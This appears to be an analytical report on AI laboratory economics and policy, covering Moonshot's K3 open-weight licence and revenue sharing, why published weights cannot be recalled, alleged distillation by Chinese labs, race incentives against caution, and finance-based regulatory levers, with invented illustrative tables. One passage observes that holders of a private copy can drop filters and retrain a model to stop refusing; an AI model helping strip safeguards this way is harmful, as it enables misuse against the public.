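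Publishing a model's weights also lets a laboratory have its model run on chips that other companies have paid for. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could buy the chips and serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

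Suppose customers would buy $100 million worth of a model's answers each month, and computing costs equal 60 per cent of revenue. One laboratory has enough chips to meet a tenth of this demand, and another has enough to meet all of it. If the second laboratory publishes its weights, it loses half its customers to other hosts. The table shows each laboratory's monthly income after computing costs, based on these invented numbers.

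| | Laboratory with few chips | Laboratory with plenty of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its weights private | $4m | $40m |
| Publishes them, and hosts pay nothing | $4m | $20m |
| Publishes them, and hosts pay 30% of their revenue | $31m | $35m |

A laboratory with few chips loses nothing by publishing its model weights, and it gains a great deal if it can charge the companies that host the model. A laboratory with many chips does best by keeping its weights private.

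Moonshot has moved toward charging companies that sell access to its models. Its July 2025 licence for K2 only required very large users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Companies can still use K3 internally for free. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. The talks were at an early stage, but some smaller cloud companies had already agreed to share revenue.

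### Rich companies that publish and poorer ones that don't

A shortage of money or chips can't fully explain why companies publish their models' weights. Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and publishes more models than any other Chinese company. Meta published its Llama models while it owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Baidu, another large company, switched from closed models to publishing weights, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

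Alibaba can afford to give models away because it sells the computing that runs them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for training and inference. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. These figures overstate the number of users because one company can download a model thousands of times.

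Needing money can also lead a company to close its models. In April 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai kept new models private, which ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed to their need for revenue. But *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reported that Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters in August. Alibaba has since sought a share of the revenue that large users earn from its new model.

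A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that American export controls on chips forced Chinese companies to make open, cheap models. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that many Chinese data centres have spare capacity for inference, and that the companies with the most chips publish the most. Spare capacity elsewhere in China doesn't help a laboratory that can't afford to rent it or whose model doesn't suit the chips, so their evidence is weaker for Moonshot than for Alibaba. Kotasthane and colleagues also expect China to start restricting its best open models around late 2028, once a few companies dominate and foreign developers depend on them.

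### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anthropic could switch off its two best models in June 2026 because no customer had a copy of them. Moonshot could not do the same with K3, because downloaded copies would keep working even if it deleted the files from Hugging Face and cancelled its agreements with hosts. If a recall destroyed 990 of 1,000 copies, users could replace them from the remaining ten within days.

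A closed developer can also repair weak safeguards after release by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests or suspending customers who keep making them. Anyone running a private copy of a published model can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing them. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law, but that will not deter people who already intend to break it.

K3's size limits who can do this. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, so storing them in memory takes 20 Nvidia H100 chips, and a working system needs more. Renting 24 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day. A criminal group could pay that, but most companies will prefer to buy access from a host, which can watch for misuse.

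Publication also has benefits, because security teams can use the same model to find weaknesses and researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. A short delay can preserve much of this benefit, because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get their own copies. Moonshot, for example, ran K3 only on its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights.

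### How distillation passes on expensive research

Capabilities can also spread without publication through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They translated some of them and produced 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

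Developers everywhere use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their model development.

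China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In the state-owned Global Times, Chen and Li (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) add that the agencies provided no evidence. Moonshot has said that K3 improved because of changes to the model's design.

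The dates raise some doubt about the details of the agencies' claims. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was less than six weeks old when K3 came out, so its data probably affected only the last stages of training.

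The companies may still have distilled American models. The dispute is mostly about how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one cause alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Training a model on another model's answers costs far less than original research. Buying 5 billion tokens of answers at an assumed price of $25 per million would cost $125,000, while OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. The buyer gets examples of what worked without paying for the experiments that failed. A laboratory's budget is therefore a better guide to whether it can produce a new capability first than to how good its model will be six months later.

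The follower still needs money for chips to train the student, engineers to select good examples, and its own methods for developing skills the student can't learn from the teacher's answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also transfers the teacher's skills without the account checks and filters around the teacher, so the follower has to pay for new ones.

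Copying leaves the original developer less time to earn back its costs. A developer that spends $1.5 billion on a training run needs $250 million a month in extra profit to recover that money over a six-month lead, or $500 million a month over a three-month lead. The developer might release its model sooner to start earning, or keep it private so that others can't distil it.

### Whether the need for revenue reduces caution

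Anthropic's computing contracts and leases will cost it roughly $17 billion every 90 days until September 2027, about as much as its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If its customers stayed, it could delay a new model for three months and still pay most of those bills with revenue from its existing products. The larger danger is that a rival would release a better model in the meantime and take its customers.

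The next table gives one laboratory's profit from a new model, depending on whether it and its only rival spend three more months testing. The figures are invented.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | $10bn | $4bn |
| Laboratory releases now | $14bn | $9bn |

Each laboratory earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and make $9 billion each, although each would have made $10 billion if both had waited. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and wants rules for the whole industry, which is what a company facing these choices would prefer.

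Suppose early release also adds a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the laboratory $120 billion in lost sales, lawsuits and share value. That reduces the average gain from releasing now by $6 billion, which makes waiting the better choice in both columns. But the owners of a laboratory worth $50 billion, Moonshot's valuation in October, can't lose more than $50 billion. Their average loss is at most $2.5 billion, so early release still pays. The same logic applies to a company that is running out of cash and has little left to lose. Most of the harm might also fall on people who own no shares in the laboratory.

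Rich laboratories have more to lose and can buy more protection. One per cent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget would have provided $192 million for testing and safeguards. The same share at Z.ai, at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, would be about $6 million a year. But wealth doesn't guarantee that a company will accept outside checks. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

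A stock market listing can weaken or strengthen a company's caution. Anthropic's founders can outvote its new shareholders, but the company still had to persuade investors to buy. Mowshowitz found that its filing only briefly mentioned existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But a listed company that hides a serious problem from investors risks lawsuits when the problem becomes public.

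Many people in the AI industry want outside help to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many such employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, so the letter is better evidence of real concern than a company's advertising.

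In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If every leading laboratory had to wait, none would lose customers to the others by waiting, but laboratories outside the law's reach could use the time to catch up.

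David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Compliance costing $50 million a year would take about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget, but about 8 per cent of Z.ai's at its recent rate of spending. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The rules could still reduce risk even if they also benefited Amodei's company.

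The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The first auditors may therefore start work before the standards are settled. The accord mainly covers companies likely to develop a new capability first, but it includes no Chinese laboratories, which are the likely source of the first release of that capability with weak safeguards.

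### Policy levers that act through finance

Governments can also influence laboratories through the people who fund them. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to investors | Companies with listed shares, such as Anthropic, Alphabet and Z.ai | Private laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, until they list |
| Conditions on public money | Laboratories that want state investment, public computing or government contracts | Laboratories that can live on private money |
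| Limits on outbound investment | A country's own investors, and foreign laboratories that want their money | Laboratories with domestic, state or third-country backers |
| Insurance and lending terms | Companies that borrow, or whose customers insist on insurance | Companies that pay from profits, and anyone running a private copy of a model |
| Limits on payments for published models | Large hosts, and developers that charge them | Companies that use a model internally, and people who ignore the licence |

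Disclosure works best for risks that could reduce the share price. An investor wants to know whether an accident might drive away customers, but has less reason to ask about harm to strangers. A regulator could require listed developers to report serious incidents and how much computing power they use for training. Reports on unreleased models would be more useful to governments, but rivals might also learn from them what to copy. Confidential reports to a testing body would avoid that problem and could also cover private companies.

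Public funding gives the Chinese government more influence over AI development than the US government has, because the Chinese state supplies most of the country's venture funding. Some Chinese provinces also pay 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. These provinces could require a safety test before a subsidised laboratory publishes its model's weights. This requirement would be easier to impose on young companies than on Alibaba or Tencent. South Korea and the European Union could attach similar conditions to the computing they provide. In the United States, Anthropic doesn't need a grant, but it might accept conditions in return for government contracts.

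Limits on outbound investment now affect little of China's venture funding. Dollar funds raised almost 14 per cent of the country's venture money in 2021 but barely 1 per cent by early 2025, and Wang expects the American rule to slow Chinese AI only slightly. Investors elsewhere could replace some of the lost money, but Gulf investors had put only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai by April 2026, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk. Investment limits also don't stop a laboratory from distilling a foreign model or downloading a published one.

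Insurers could charge careless developers more. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident would justify a yearly premium of at least $100 million, and a developer that halved the risk could save half of that. But insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate the chance, and they limit how much they will pay. If a policy covered only the first $1 billion, its fair price would be $10 million, and the developer would have much less reason to reduce the risk. A bank that finances a data centre can also demand safety audits, but it mainly cares whether the tenant pays the rent, which an accident that harms the public may not affect.

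Because Moonshot charges hosts, the US government has another way to restrict it. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban people from merely downloading open weights, because downloading could count as a transfer of information. Interconnected points out that the government can more easily block a revenue-sharing contract, because it is a business deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting would cut Moonshot's income and remove K3 from the large American clouds, but it would leave existing copies in place. Moonshot could respond by keeping its next model private, or by letting hosts use the weights for free, which would make the model harder to ban.
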